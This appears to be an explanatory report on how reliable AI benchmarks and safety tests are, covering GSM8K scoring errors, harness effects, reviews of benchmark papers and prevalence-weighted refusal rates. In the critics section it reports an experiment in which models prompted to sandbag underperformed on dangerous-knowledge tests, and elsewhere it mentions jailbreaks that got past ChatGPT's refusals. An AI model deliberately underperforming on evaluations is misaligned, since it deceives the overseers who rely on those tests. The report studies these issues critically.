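# How reliable AI benchmarks and safety tests are: what studies of benchmarking practice have found, and the reforms proposed

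## What a benchmark score claims, and the ways the claim can fail

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a standard set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Most of the systems tested today are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers choose products partly based on those scores, and government institutes run their own tests. Researchers now also study the tests themselves. Much of this meta-research, or research about how research is done, concerns the gap between a score and what people take it to mean.

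*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when computer buyers compared machines on prototype jobs. In the 1980s, IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency, brought the idea to speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors attempted the same task with the same public training data, and a referee scored their entries. Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, the rule that reduces many right and wrong answers to one number. The combination must also represent some task or ability and be accepted by researchers as a shared way to compare methods. The early tasks were narrow and practical, so doing well on the test came close to doing well at the job. Later benchmarks claimed to measure broad abilities such as "language understanding", which no finite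 set of questions can fully cover.

The individual questions in a benchmark are called items. The grader decides whether an answer counts as correct or safe. It can be a check for an exact match with an answer key, a suite of software tests, a person, or another language model, which researchers call an LLM judge. The harness (or scaffold) is the software around the model during a test. It supplies the prompt and any tools, limits time and length, and picks the final answer out of the model's text. Harnesses matter most for agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.

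Safety benchmarks are meant to measure how readily a system produces harmful output or takes harmful actions, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily rank higher. GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence, but Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that a safety benchmark may rightly rank GPT-5 lower, because only GPT-5 is capable enough to help design a weapon. The risk also depends on the user, since the skill that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can help someone do harm. Many safety benchmarks use proxies for harm, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Yu and colleagues object that halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual harm.

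### GSM8K, from phenomenon to claim

GSM8K is a good example because so many people have already examined it closely. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the benchmark in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 school-level math word problems, roughly 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them.

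*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain. The first link is the phenomenon someone wants to measure, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task turns that phenomenon into something a model can do, such as answering a word problem with a number. The metric turns the answers into a score, such as the percentage that exactly match the key. The last link is the claim someone makes based on the score.

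People can read more into a benchmark score than the task tests. Cobbe and colleagues presented the GSM8K problems as a probe of "informal reasoning ability", which is easily extended to reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people extend the results to logical reasoning. Even the narrower claim about school mathematics is complicated, because a model needs both reading comprehension and calculation to solve a problem, and a wrong answer does not reveal which skill was missing. Cobbe and colleagues also gave their own models a calculator, so a test without one measures something slightly different.

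One way to check the claim is to change the questions slightly. When *GSM-Plus* (2024) did this, the accuracy of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, fell from 93.25% to 85.58%, while people did no worse on the altered questions than on the originals. These figures don't describe current models, but they show that a model could score above 90% and still be more easily thrown off by small changes than people are.

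The metric can also fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. A model writes several lines of working, and software has to find the answer in them. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated one set of answers to the 1,319 test problems with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and scored it with three different extraction rules. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. In another experiment, Verma changed only the maximum length of an answer. The model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), but 0.08% with a limit of eight, which cut off every answer.

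Such errors can even reverse a conclusion. A widely used harness has two rules for extracting GSM8K answers, and *vSkipper* (2026) reports a comparison of a modified model with its original under both. The modified model scored 5.53 points lower than the original under the first rule and 5.31 points higher under the second. The first rule takes the last number in the text. The modified model sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and the software recorded 95 as the answer. The second rule requires a set format, which the original model failed to use on a fifth of the problems.

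Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may remember an answer it could not have worked out. To measure this effect, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and kept them private. The new problems closely matched the old ones. Annotators asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones were right 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%, and people solved both sets at about the same rate. Some models still scored up to 8% lower on the new set. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to drop more, though the relationship was loose. A contaminated model can still solve new problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but solved more than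 half of the new set.

Finally, a benchmark can saturate, meaning that leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. This has happened to GSM8K, on which the best models scored above 95% by mid-2024. Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the answer key. In one of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues printed, six people at a party have 36 sodas. Three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to the total and arrives at 11, so a grader with that key would mark the right answer wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that in most of the benchmarks it examined, faulty labels accounted for more than half of the apparent failures. The rest included real failures, which researchers will miss if they dismiss the last few per cent as noise.

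### Validity and its parts

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they need an argument that a test of either measures what it is supposed to. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability or property that a test is meant to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that testers must investigate it whenever no external measure fully defines the quality being tested. Reasoning and safety also lack such a measure, so benchmarks for them need the same investigation.

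Several kinds of evidence can support the claim a score makes. Content validity is the extent to which the test items fairly sample the whole field. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Such an exam uses convenient numbers, so a good score would not show how well a model handles large ones. Predictive validity is the extent to which a score forecasts a later outcome. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Ecological validity, a later term, is how closely the test resembles real conditions. Cronbach and Meehl mention a multiple-choice spelling test used in place of dictation. It may work well as a substitute, but it does not resemble ordinary writing, in which people have to produce the spellings themselves.

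The remaining two, convergent and discriminant validity, come from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other, independent measures of the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl had already imagined an example, a new anxiety test that correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. A test has discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of something else. The classic failure is a 1930s test of "social intelligence" whose memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts each correlated more closely with the matching part of a general mental alertness test than with one another. This left little reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate trait. The same problem arises with language models, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything.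 Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract "capabilities" from benchmark scores, they often get a proxy for model size.

### Validity, reliability and reproducibility

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement on the same system gives the same result. Reproducibility is whether other people can obtain the published result from the published materials. Both are easily confused with validity, but a test can have one of the three and lack another.

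The run with the eight-token limit is reliable but not valid. Anyone who repeated it with the same settings would again get a score close to zero, but that score would still be worthless as evidence about arithmetic.

A result can also be reliable and fail to reproduce. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on the same questions and hardware and changed only the inference engine, the software that executes a model. On GSM8K, one small reasoning model scored 78.47% with the reference engine and 61.87% with another. Within each engine, the score was identical across twelve random seeds. So a team could repeat its own test and get the same score every time, while another team using the other engine got a score 16.6 points different and didn't know why, because papers rarely name the engine. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts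 designed to get around its safeguards, also varied by 8.9 points between engines. The models mostly kept their ranking because large gaps separated them, but two closely matched models swapped places on a science benchmark.

It is harder to say what a valid but unreliable test would be. Benchmark scores need error bars because a single result is weak evidence of anything if a second attempt could easily go the other way. This is true even when the test seems excellent, such as giving an agent a real task from a real office to test its ability to do office work.

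### Why comparing model families is harder

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a training lineage, such as successive versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Two models in a family often format their answers similarly, follow similar rules about what to refuse and have overlapping training data. A flaw in the test therefore tends to affect both scores about equally and cancel out in the difference between them. There is much less reason to expect this when comparing models from different families.

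The harness is the obstacle with the most evidence, and that evidence is mixed. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, the coding tool made by the model's developer, Anthropic. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects such cases and compares them with the 2- to 4-point gains that papers commonly present as progress. In contrast, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models from different developers on 36 AI research tasks in three harness settings and ranked them in the same order each time. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the harness moved a coding model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, mostly within the noise, although tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

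The benchmark probably explains some of the disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, and the coefficient ranged from 0.151 on one web-browsing benchmark (with a very wide margin of error) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Running every model in the same harness does not solve the problem either. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models varies by benchmark, so any single choice will favour some models over others.

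Reasoning budgets cause a similar problem. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers let users adjust how much, so the same limit on total length does not give every model an equal chance. In Verma's test on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens used, on average, all 256 on reasoning, and scored 8.4%.

Model families also differ in how readily they refuse requests. A refusal usually counts as a failure on a capability test and a success on a safety test, so a cautious model can seem less capable and safer than a less cautious one with the same knowledge. Each family also has its own chat template, the hidden markers that show where a user's turn ends and the model's begins, and a mistake in the template can degrade a model's performance without any visible error.

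NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends using the same graders and scoring criteria for every model, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do at its best. That seems right, but the results then also depend on how much effort the evaluator put into each model. There are still few common rules for such choices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice about the US standards institute's 2026 draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

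Outsiders can do least about training data, because they generally cannot inspect it. In the 2024 experiment with new school problems, the Phi and Mistral families scored lower than on the old test across almost all sizes and versions, while the scores of GPT, Claude and Gemini hardly fell. The old test had therefore inflated the scores of some developers' models and not others. Mistral's largest model, however, showed no sign of this inflation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve the problems whether or not it has seen them.

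### How researchers examine the tests

No single method catches all of these faults. The most direct is to read the papers that introduce benchmarks, as Bean and colleagues did with 445 of them. Readers can see what the authors defined, justified, reported and left out, including whether an evaluation of agents recorded anything about the agents' users. But a well-argued paper can still present a bad test. Scoring benchmarks against a checklist can also miss a bad test, though it does establish whether documentation exists and whether outsiders can run the code.

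Auditors examine the test items and graders, and find wrong answer keys and software that misreads answers. Repeated runs of one model on the same test measure the noise in its score. Comparing rankings across many tests checks convergent and discriminant validity. It can show that two tests disagree about which model family is ahead, but not which test is right. The best evidence on predictive and ecological validity comes from trials in which people use the systems for actual work. Leaderboard records and interviews provide evidence of how people behave, such as which scores developers choose to submit and what engineers and buyers do with them.

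## What reviews of benchmark papers found

Two large reviews cover papers that introduce benchmarks, one by Bean and colleagues on language model benchmarks in general and one by Yu and colleagues on safety benchmarks. A third review, by a team at the European Commission's research centre, covers critiques of benchmarking.

### 445 language model benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. Many of these only reported results on someone else's benchmark, so the team used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen out papers that did not focus on introducing a new one. A group of 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand, rejected 77, and answered a fixed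 list of questions about each of the other 445.

Screening with a language model saves months of reading but can lose relevant papers. The team checked the model against human judgement on 50 papers and found that it kept eight of the nine a person would have kept. That is encouraging, but with only nine relevant papers in the check, the true share of relevant papers it misses could be anywhere from close to zero to a third.

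The experts' questions covered the phenomenon being measured, then the task, the metric and the claim. Most of the papers (78.2%) define the phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, meaning that researchers use many competing definitions or have no clear one. For example, researchers dispute how to define "harmlessness" but not the ability to navigate a two-dimensional map. About two in five benchmarks therefore have a definition that most researchers would accept.

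A benchmark can reasonably use a contested definition, since anyone measuring harmlessness has to choose one, and stating it is better than leaving readers to guess. Comparing scores becomes a problem when two benchmarks use the same word for different things.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer a question in ordinary language. Many more, 40.7%, use at least some invented tasks, such as reading a made-up conversation and answering questions about what each character believes. Reused data from earlier benchmarks appears in 42.6% of the benchmarks, and items generated by a language model appear in 31.2%.

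How a benchmark's items are selected matters as much as where they come from. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data are easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on it partly. Items chosen this way may be good questions, but if nobody has defined the larger set of problems they stand for, a score on them is weak evidence about the rest of that set. Only 17.1% of benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined set.

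Most benchmarks (81.3%) use exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results. This is probably the most worrying number in the review for anyone choosing between models, because the other 84% give readers no statistical help in judging whether a two-point gap between models is more than luck.

Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% present some evidence that their benchmark is valid. The standard for evidence was low, since a paper could meet it by using real-world tasks or by arguing that its design captured what users want. About a third (32.4%) compare the models with people, and 35.2% compare their results with those of a similar benchmark.

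Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% of papers compare their benchmark with a more realistic setting, but the detailed counts in their codebook suggest that far fewer do. Reviewers marked 119 benchmarks as realistic in themselves, so that no comparison was needed. They marked only 23, roughly one in twenty, as actually comparing their results with results from a more realistic setting, for example by checking whether models that pass a medical exam also help doctors in practice. Such comparisons are some of the most useful evidence a benchmark paper can offer about performance outside the test.

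Reviewers were asked whether a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition, and they answered yes 435 times and no 18 times. So people who write benchmark papers seldom overclaim by their own definitions. Much of the overreach may happen later, when a developer or a journalist cites the score without the definition. But there may also be few "no" answers because some definitions are so loose that almost any claim fits them.

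### How often two reviewers agreed

Many of these answers depend on judgement, and most papers had only one main reviewer. To see how much that mattered, the team had two people independently review a random sample of 46 papers. They measured agreement with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which takes the share of cases where both reviewers gave the same answer and corrects it for guessing. If a question has *k* possible answers, then

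kappa = (agreement − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than if both reviewers had picked answers at random. The average across 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues describe as moderate.

Agreement on individual questions varied widely around that average. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether a benchmark was publicly available (0.939), but much less on several of the main findings.

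| What the reviewers recorded | Share of papers | Kappa for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| Definition is contested (where there is one) | 47.8% | 0.32 |
| Uses convenience sampling, wholly or partly | 39.3% | 0.12 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not listed |
| Presents evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |
| Compares results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% | 0.22 |
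| Compares models with people | 32.4% | 0.61 |
| Keeps its claims within its definition | 96% | 0.85 |

Agreement was lowest in the first row. When two reviewers judged whether a paper defined its phenomenon, they gave the same answer 53.66% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, that gives a kappa of 2 × 0.5366 − 1 = 0.073, barely better than chance. Even this may overstate their agreement, because two people who each said yes at random 78% of the time would agree on about 66% of papers. The reviewers probably had different ideas of what counts as a definition, so the 78.2% is best treated as a rough sign that most authors write something about what they are measuring.

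The split between fully and partly convenient data is similarly unreliable, and other reviewers might well have drawn it elsewhere. The 16.0% figure is probably more reliable, because spotting error bars and statistical tests takes less interpretation than judging a definition. But this is a guess, since the published agreement figures don't include that question.

The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, because the team searched conference proceedings. Companies sometimes release these benchmarks alongside the models they are meant to show off. The sample does include some industry work, with 186 papers by authors from both universities and industry and another 33 from industry alone.

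It is unclear in which direction this omission biases the results. Conference reviewers may insist on definitions and baselines, which would make the conference papers look better than the field as a whole. But large developers can afford more checking than most university groups. The sample also stops in 2024, and the number of papers was rising steeply every year, so it misses a lot of newer work.

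### 210 safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues defined safety broadly, as any effort to reduce harm from AI. They searched conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" together with words such as "safety", "alignment", "bias", "privacy" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Their review therefore covers benchmarks for fairness and resistance to attack as well as benchmarks for dangerous requests.

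Yu and colleagues then coded the papers in batches until new batches stopped producing new patterns, which happened after 160 benchmarks. They continued to 210 to make sure. Researchers who analyse interviews often use this stopping rule, known as saturation. It is a sensible way to find out what kinds of flaw exist, but less suited to estimating how common each flaw is, which calls for a random sample. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result. They advise treating the exact counts as indications of a trend.

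Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only risks that researchers already knew about and understood. The standard example is toxic language, which there are established ways to detect. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to test for other risks too, because an undiscovered failure can do real damage. But a benchmark needs a rule for deciding which answers are unsafe, and that rule is difficult to write for a danger nobody has thought of. Open-ended attacks on a model seem better suited to finding new risks, which can then be added to benchmarks.

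The scoring is easier to criticise. In 166 benchmarks, the main or only measure is the share of answers that fall into one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. A mild insult and usable instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, based on earlier research, industry standards or companies' usage policies. The others rely on the authors' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

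Most of the tests are also much simpler than real use. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model receives only single messages, so a risk that builds up over a long conversation would not appear. And 186 use a fixed set of test data.

Yu and colleagues found that 198 of the 210 benchmark papers, or 94%, acknowledge uncertainty, while Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the papers in their review use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Differences between the samples may partly explain this gap, but the two teams also counted different things. Yu and colleagues counted papers that mention uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer, which is much easier than estimating how uncertain a score is.

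### From refusal rates to exposure

A refusal rate describes how a model responds to a set of test prompts, in whatever proportions the benchmark's authors chose. In real use, some kinds of dangerous request are far more common than others. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

Multiplying the share of test requests that the model does not refuse by the share of real messages that belong to the same category gives an estimate of how often, per message, the model would go along with a request of that kind.

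They demonstrate the method on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024 that newer models have replaced, so the numbers are only illustrative. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of 5,694 risky prompts whose categories come from government regulations and company policies. An LLM judge scores the answers. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations with people who agreed to share their data in return for free access.

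In the self-harm category, for example, the model refused 97.8% of the test prompts and failed to refuse 2.2%. About 0.05% of the real messages fell into this category. Multiplying 0.022 by 0.0005 gives 0.000011, or 11 messages in a million. The table gives the inputs for all four categories and the results in messages per million.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result, per million | Recomputed, per million |
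|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 11,500 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 1,200 | 9,010 |

The first two results are right, but the last two do not follow from the printed inputs. The figure for violence is impossible, because a prevalence of 0.79% means 7,900 violent messages per million, and a model cannot go along with 11,500 of them. Swapping the two prevalences gives exactly the last two results as printed, so someone probably multiplied by the wrong row. The breakdown in *WildChat* confirms the printed prevalences.

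With the printed inputs, the correct figures are about 1.5 messages in 1,000 for violence and 9 in 1,000 for sexual content. The refusal rates may also be in the wrong rows, in which case the correct figures would be 1.2 in 1,000 for violence and 11.5 in 1,000 for sexual content. Either way, the figure for sexual content is well above the one for violence, the reverse of the printed order. The error appears even in the version of the paper that includes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model.

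The main argument still holds after the correction. Judged by failure rate alone, the model did worst on violence, at 19.4%, about nine times the rate for self-harm. Weighting by prevalence puts sexual content first and widens the gap between the highest and lowest categories to a factor of about 800. A developer with limited time might set different priorities after seeing the weighted figures.

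But the answer depends heavily on where the prevalences come from. They are the shares of messages that OpenAI's automatic moderation tool flagged, not hand counts of hateful or violent requests, and such tools often disagree. In *WildChat*, that tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages as toxic and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% of messages were flagged by both. *WildChat* also warns that its chatbot was anonymous, which may have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names.

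They also ran the OpenAI tool on several other collections, so the calculation can be redone with different prevalences. In ShareGPT, another set of chatbot conversations, the tool flagged only 0.08% of messages as sexual and 0.06% as violent. With those figures, the same model would comply with about 122 sexual and 116 violent requests per million. The large gap between the two categories nearly disappears, although the model's refusal rates haven't changed.

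Prevalence also varies between services. *ShareChat* (2025) used Detoxify, which scores text for toxicity, to compare conversations from five services. The mean score was 0.0407 for conversations with Claude, 0.0146 for ChatGPT and 0.0088 for Perplexity. Users' messages scored higher than the models' replies overall, so these differences may reflect who uses each service, and for what, as much as the models themselves. The example from Yu and colleagues combines an Anthropic model's refusals with messages that people sent to ChatGPT. A developer using the method in practice would need prevalences from its own service.

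### Why an answered request is not yet a harm

The calculation stops at a model's reply to a suspicious request. Several things have to happen before anyone gets hurt, and the reply itself may be harmless. *AIR-Bench 2024* treats a higher refusal rate as better, but acknowledges that refusing everything may not be ideal, since needs differ between countries and uses. In its tests, the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of the risky requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, law and finance. A refusal rate cannot show which of the answers may have been dangerous and which may have been sensible advice.

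*AIR-Bench 2024* also tests the model alone, though a real product may have a separate filter that blocks some replies or a person who checks them.

Multiplying the two numbers also makes sense only if the model refuses real requests about as often as it refuses test prompts from the same category, which is doubtful. People who want forbidden material often use jailbreaks they find online. One jailbreak for sexual stories appeared 3,903 times in *WildChat*, from 211 users, and it worked against ChatGPT about 62% of the time. A refusal rate measured with plain requests would make the model look much safer than it is with these users. With other users, the model could look less safe than it is, because a moderation tool may flag a violent scene in an ordinary novel that no model needs to refuse.

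The person may also do nothing with the answer, or may have been able to find the same thing with a search engine. Some harms are much worse than others. Self-harm has the lowest calibrated frequency of the four categories, but a single bad answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. Yu and colleagues also distinguish how often something happens from how bad it is.

They try to bridge the rest of the gap with a rough estimate of what copyright violations might cost a company. It multiplies five numbers:

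- In a benchmark called HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo complied with about 0.6% of copyright-related requests that used known jailbreaks.
- About 1% of real queries contain a well-known jailbreak. This stands in for the share that are jailbreaks aimed at copyrighted material, for which there is no good estimate.
- About 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, judging by the ratio of US copyright suits to takedown notices.
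- A platform with 1,000 daily users, each sending ten queries, handles 3.65 million queries a year.
- A typical damages award is about $31,600.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000. They present the calculation as an illustration of how the steps fit together, and it makes every assumption visible, but some of the assumptions look wrong. On these numbers, a platform with a thousand daily users would face a copyright suit roughly every two years, which seems far too often.

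The damages figure errs in the other direction. The formula requires the average award, but $31,600 is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, which limits the effect of very large awards. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average would be about 13 times higher. The final figure could therefore easily be off by a factor of ten either way.

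A newer study of current models shows how this kind of weighting affects comparisons between model families. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to US teenagers who describe mental health problems, and combined the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each service. An LLM judge scored the responses, and its ratings exactly matched a human expert's on 77% of a sample of 30. For conversations about suicide attempts, Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5.

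GPT-5.6 Sol has a larger total estimated harm than Claude Sonnet 5 because the calculation gives ChatGPT a platform share of 59% and Claude a share of 3%. Both models fell below the "Good" standard in 12.5% of cases. Dividing the estimated harm by the estimated number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, so the OpenAI model did somewhat better per conversation. The total is the right number for a health official deciding which company to call first, but a parent choosing a chatbot would want the per-conversation figure.

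### What the critics have found

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 studies that focus on problems with benchmarks. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but write in their own names. The question matters to European regulators because the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk".

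The team began with well-known critical papers, then looked up the papers they cited and later papers that cited them. They included work from 2014 to 2024, more than half of it from 2023 or later, from computer science and other fields such as sociology, philosophy and economics. They left out papers that introduce new benchmarks, reasoning that most such authors accept the basic idea of benchmarking without question.

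This makes the review by Eriksson and colleagues useful for identifying kinds of flaw, but not for judging how common they are. Every study in it is there because its authors had a criticism to make, so the number of studies about a flaw reflects critics' interest in it. Eriksson and colleagues sort the criticisms into nine overlapping classes. The main ones follow.

**Poor data and documentation.** It is often hard to find out who made a dataset, when and how. Flaws in the data can let a model succeed for the wrong reason. One medical model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, which many of the patients already had. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, the model's performance fell by more than 20%.

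**Weak construct validity.** Critics who examined four fairness benchmarks for language models found that their creators had not clearly defined terms such as "stereotype" or "offensive language". Bean and colleagues found contested definitions across a much wider range of benchmarks, but reading just four closely makes it possible to trace the logical failures that result in the test items.

One study compared existing medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they wanted from AI. Most of the benchmarks did not match those needs, and the tasks clinicians most wanted help with had no benchmarks.

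Most benchmarks test text, and safety tests are almost entirely in English. Researchers usually run each test once, on one model at a time, although people use models over long periods and alongside other software. A single score also shows little about how a model fails, which may matter more for safety than how often it succeeds.

**Commercial pressure and gaming.** High scores attract customers and investors, so developers have reasons to chase them. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Contamination can produce high scores more cheaply. In 2023, two critics found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to a programming contest site before 5 September 2021, but none added later.

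Developers may also want a low score, for instance to avoid safety regulation. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and both did while performing normally on harmless tests. The experiment shows that sandbagging is possible, but it is not evidence that any developer has done it.

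A benchmark can become standard because a famous paper happened to use it. For decades, computer vision researchers tested their methods on a picture cropped from a 1972 issue of *Playboy* that someone had brought into a laboratory.

The evidence for these complaints is uneven. The X-ray and programming examples are strong because researchers changed the data, or compared old problems with new ones, and performance fell sharply. Claims about commercial pressure rely more on interviews and argument. Companies clearly advertise their scores, but it is much less certain how far this has distorted any particular benchmark. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sections draw on many studies and others on only a few, because they wanted to cover a wide range of concerns.

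The three reviews don't independently confirm one another, because all of them build on Raji and colleagues' critique, and Yu and colleagues also cite Bean and colleagues. Researchers who start from the same theory of validity are likely to look for the same faults.

### What reading papers can establish

If hardly any authors report comparing their results with real use, that is a pattern across the field that no single author could have noticed. Conference organisers could act on it, and both Yu and colleagues and Bean and colleagues offer checklists for doing so.

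A paper that reports no statistical tests or error bars may still have accurate scores. Researchers may have run a test and left it out for lack of space. The benchmark may also have enough questions to separate two models reliably, in which case omitting the error bars is bad practice but the ranking is sound.

It is more worrying when a benchmark does well in a review but contains errors. Bean and colleagues credit GSM8K with having people check its questions before release and with reporting standard deviations over several runs. Yet its answer key has the wrong answer to a question about adding up sodas, and a reviewer filling in a questionnaire has no reason to redo the sum.

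Paper reviews also count every benchmark equally. One that nobody used after the conference has the same weight among the 445 as one that appears in every model announcement. The percentages therefore understate the quality of the scores people see if popular benchmarks are better than average, and overstate it if they are worse. To find out which, reviewers would have to weight each benchmark by how much people use it, and none of the three teams did.

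Finally, the codebook that Bean and colleagues used covers definitions, data, scoring and claims in great detail, but it has no question about how people experience or work with the system under test, so their review has no findings on that subject. This hardly matters for a set of school mathematics problems, but it matters a good deal for an agent meant to work alongside someone all day. A separate review of agent evaluations covers that question.

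## How few agent evaluations measure the people involved

Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) checked papers that evaluate AI agents for human-centred metrics. These measure how people experience or work with a system, such as how far users trust an agent, how easy they find it to use and how tiring it is to supervise. By their count, 30% of the papers had one. The paper's title states their conclusion: *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, guidance from a US health-care coalition, cites the paper in support of checking that a test plan covers more than task success.

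### What the review counted

The team screened 138 papers and kept 84, dated from January 2023 to April 2025. Academic papers and company white papers were eligible if they evaluated an agent and stated at least one metric or result. Reviewers went through each paper twice with a checklist, marking yes or no for each of four kinds of metric, and a third person settled unclear cases.

| What the paper reports | Examples | Share of papers |
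|---|---|---|
| Technical metrics | task success, speed, computing used | 83% |
| Safety and governance metrics | resistance to attack, failure rates, fairness audits | 53% |
| Human-centred metrics | trust, usability, workload, satisfaction | 30% |
| Economic metrics | time or money saved, return on investment | 30% |
| Both technical and human-centred metrics | | 15% |
| Any measurement over time | | 5% |

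Thirty percent of the 84 papers is about 25, and 5% is about four. One yes on the checklist gave a paper a yes for the whole category, so a months-long study of nurses counts the same as one survey question about satisfaction.

Only 18% of the human-centred measures used validated instruments, which are questionnaires that researchers have already checked against other evidence. The best known is NASA-TLX, in which people rate the mental demand, time pressure, frustration and other burdens of a task. TrAAIT covers trust, with questions about whether an AI system seems credible, reliable and useful. A team that writes its own question about whether people liked the agent can't easily compare the answers with anyone else's.

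### Checking the percentages

The review also gives separate rates for academic and industry papers. Technical metrics appear in 96% of the academic papers and 87% of the industry ones, and human-centred metrics appear in 34% and 57%. Both groups are therefore above the overall rates, which are 83% for technical metrics and 30% for human-centred ones. These figures can't all be right if the two groups together make up the sample, because an overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates and has to fall between them.

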